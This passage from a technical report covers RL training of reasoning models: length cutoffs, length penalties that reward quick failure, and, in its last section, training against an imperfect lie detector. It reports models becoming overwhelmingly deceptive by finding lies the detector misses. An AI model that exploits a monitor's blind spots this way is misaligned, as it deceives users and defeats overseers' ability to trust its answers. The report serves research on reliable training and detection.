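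Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, make the strongest case for a plain cutoff. They gave zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens. At the start, nearly half of the questions had zero reward on all 16 attempts, which is the usual problem with starting from a tight limit. They kept the limit and changed the learning algorithm, mainly by skipping questions whose attempts all earned the same reward and by scaling rewards across the whole batch. A 7-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and the model's accuracy rose slightly on all five benchmarks.

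More elaborate length penalties, used with the same algorithm, traded accuracy against length with no overall improvement. Training with the cutoff also took less compute, because the software didn't have to generate the rest of an overlong answer.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tightened the limit in stages instead, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% when training started at 2,000, with answers of similar length. Tightening in stages didn't help a 32-billion-parameter model. The staged models also had three rounds of training, which may explain some of the gain.

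The tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens, far above the 2,000-token training limit. Without the cutoff, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in stages averaged 3,370 tokens overall and 5,301 on the AIME questions. Training had made its answers shorter, but the model still needed the cutoff to stay within the limit.

### When a length penalty rewards giving up

A length penalty can teach a model to fail quickly. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward depending on the answer's length. When every attempt at a question fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward.

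This matters even when the penalty is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, because GRPO divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation. In Yu's example, a group of failures has rewards between about −0.30 and −0.05. After the division, the differences between these failures are as large as those between right and wrong answers in other groups. Lowering the penalty weight doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation together. Training collapsed at weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

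The fix is to skip groups in which every answer is wrong, judging by correctness rather than by the penalised reward. In one run each on the *DAPO* trainer, final accuracy was 76% when the rule used correctness and 16% when it used the penalised reward. In the penalised-reward run, the average answer shrank from 266 tokens to 14. *DAPO*'s published settings already use correctness, so they avoid the problem.

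Removing the division also prevented the collapse. Lamb and colleagues trained without the division, which may be why Linear-Cost worked well for them even though it also favours quick failures. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proposes a third solution, which is to reward brevity only in correct answers.

### Limits that the environment can't measure

Tokens and tool calls are easy to limit because the environment counts them exactly. Deception can't be counted this way, so to enforce a rule like "Do not deceive the user", the designer needs a person or a program to judge each answer. A reward floor can then apply only to the deception that this judge detects.

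Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied training that relies on an imperfect lie detector. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about information in the prompt. The detector examined the model's internal activity. Their labelling scheme gave truthful answers a reward of 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2, to represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them.

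If the detector caught a random share p of lies, the average reward for lying would be 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. This is less than the reward of 1 for honesty when p is above one third, so catching 40% of lies should be enough to make honesty earn more on average. In the experiments, however, models trained with GRPO became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

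The likely reason is that the detector tends to miss certain kinds of lies. A model that learns by trial and error can find those lies, and each one earns a reward of 2, however large the penalty for detected lies is.

The trained model's answers were deceptive 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. Almost none of the lies in the second case triggered the detector. A reward floor based on that detector would hardly ever stop an episode, and thousands of clean test episodes wouldn't show that the model was honest if the test used the same detector.

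Models also stayed honest with weaker detectors if training strongly penalised them for moving away from an honest starting model. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave recommend training with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies and checking the result with a separate detector not used in training. They used a single dataset and counted only direct contradictions of the prompt as lies, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

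False alarms make a stop harder to use. Suppose the research assistant takes 30 turns per question and a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest turns. If each flag ends the episode, about 26% of completely honest episodes end early. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% lowers this to 3%, but in Cundy and Gleave's tests the same change reduced the share of lies caught from about 91% to 68%. The lower figure is in the range where models trained with GRPO learned to deceive.
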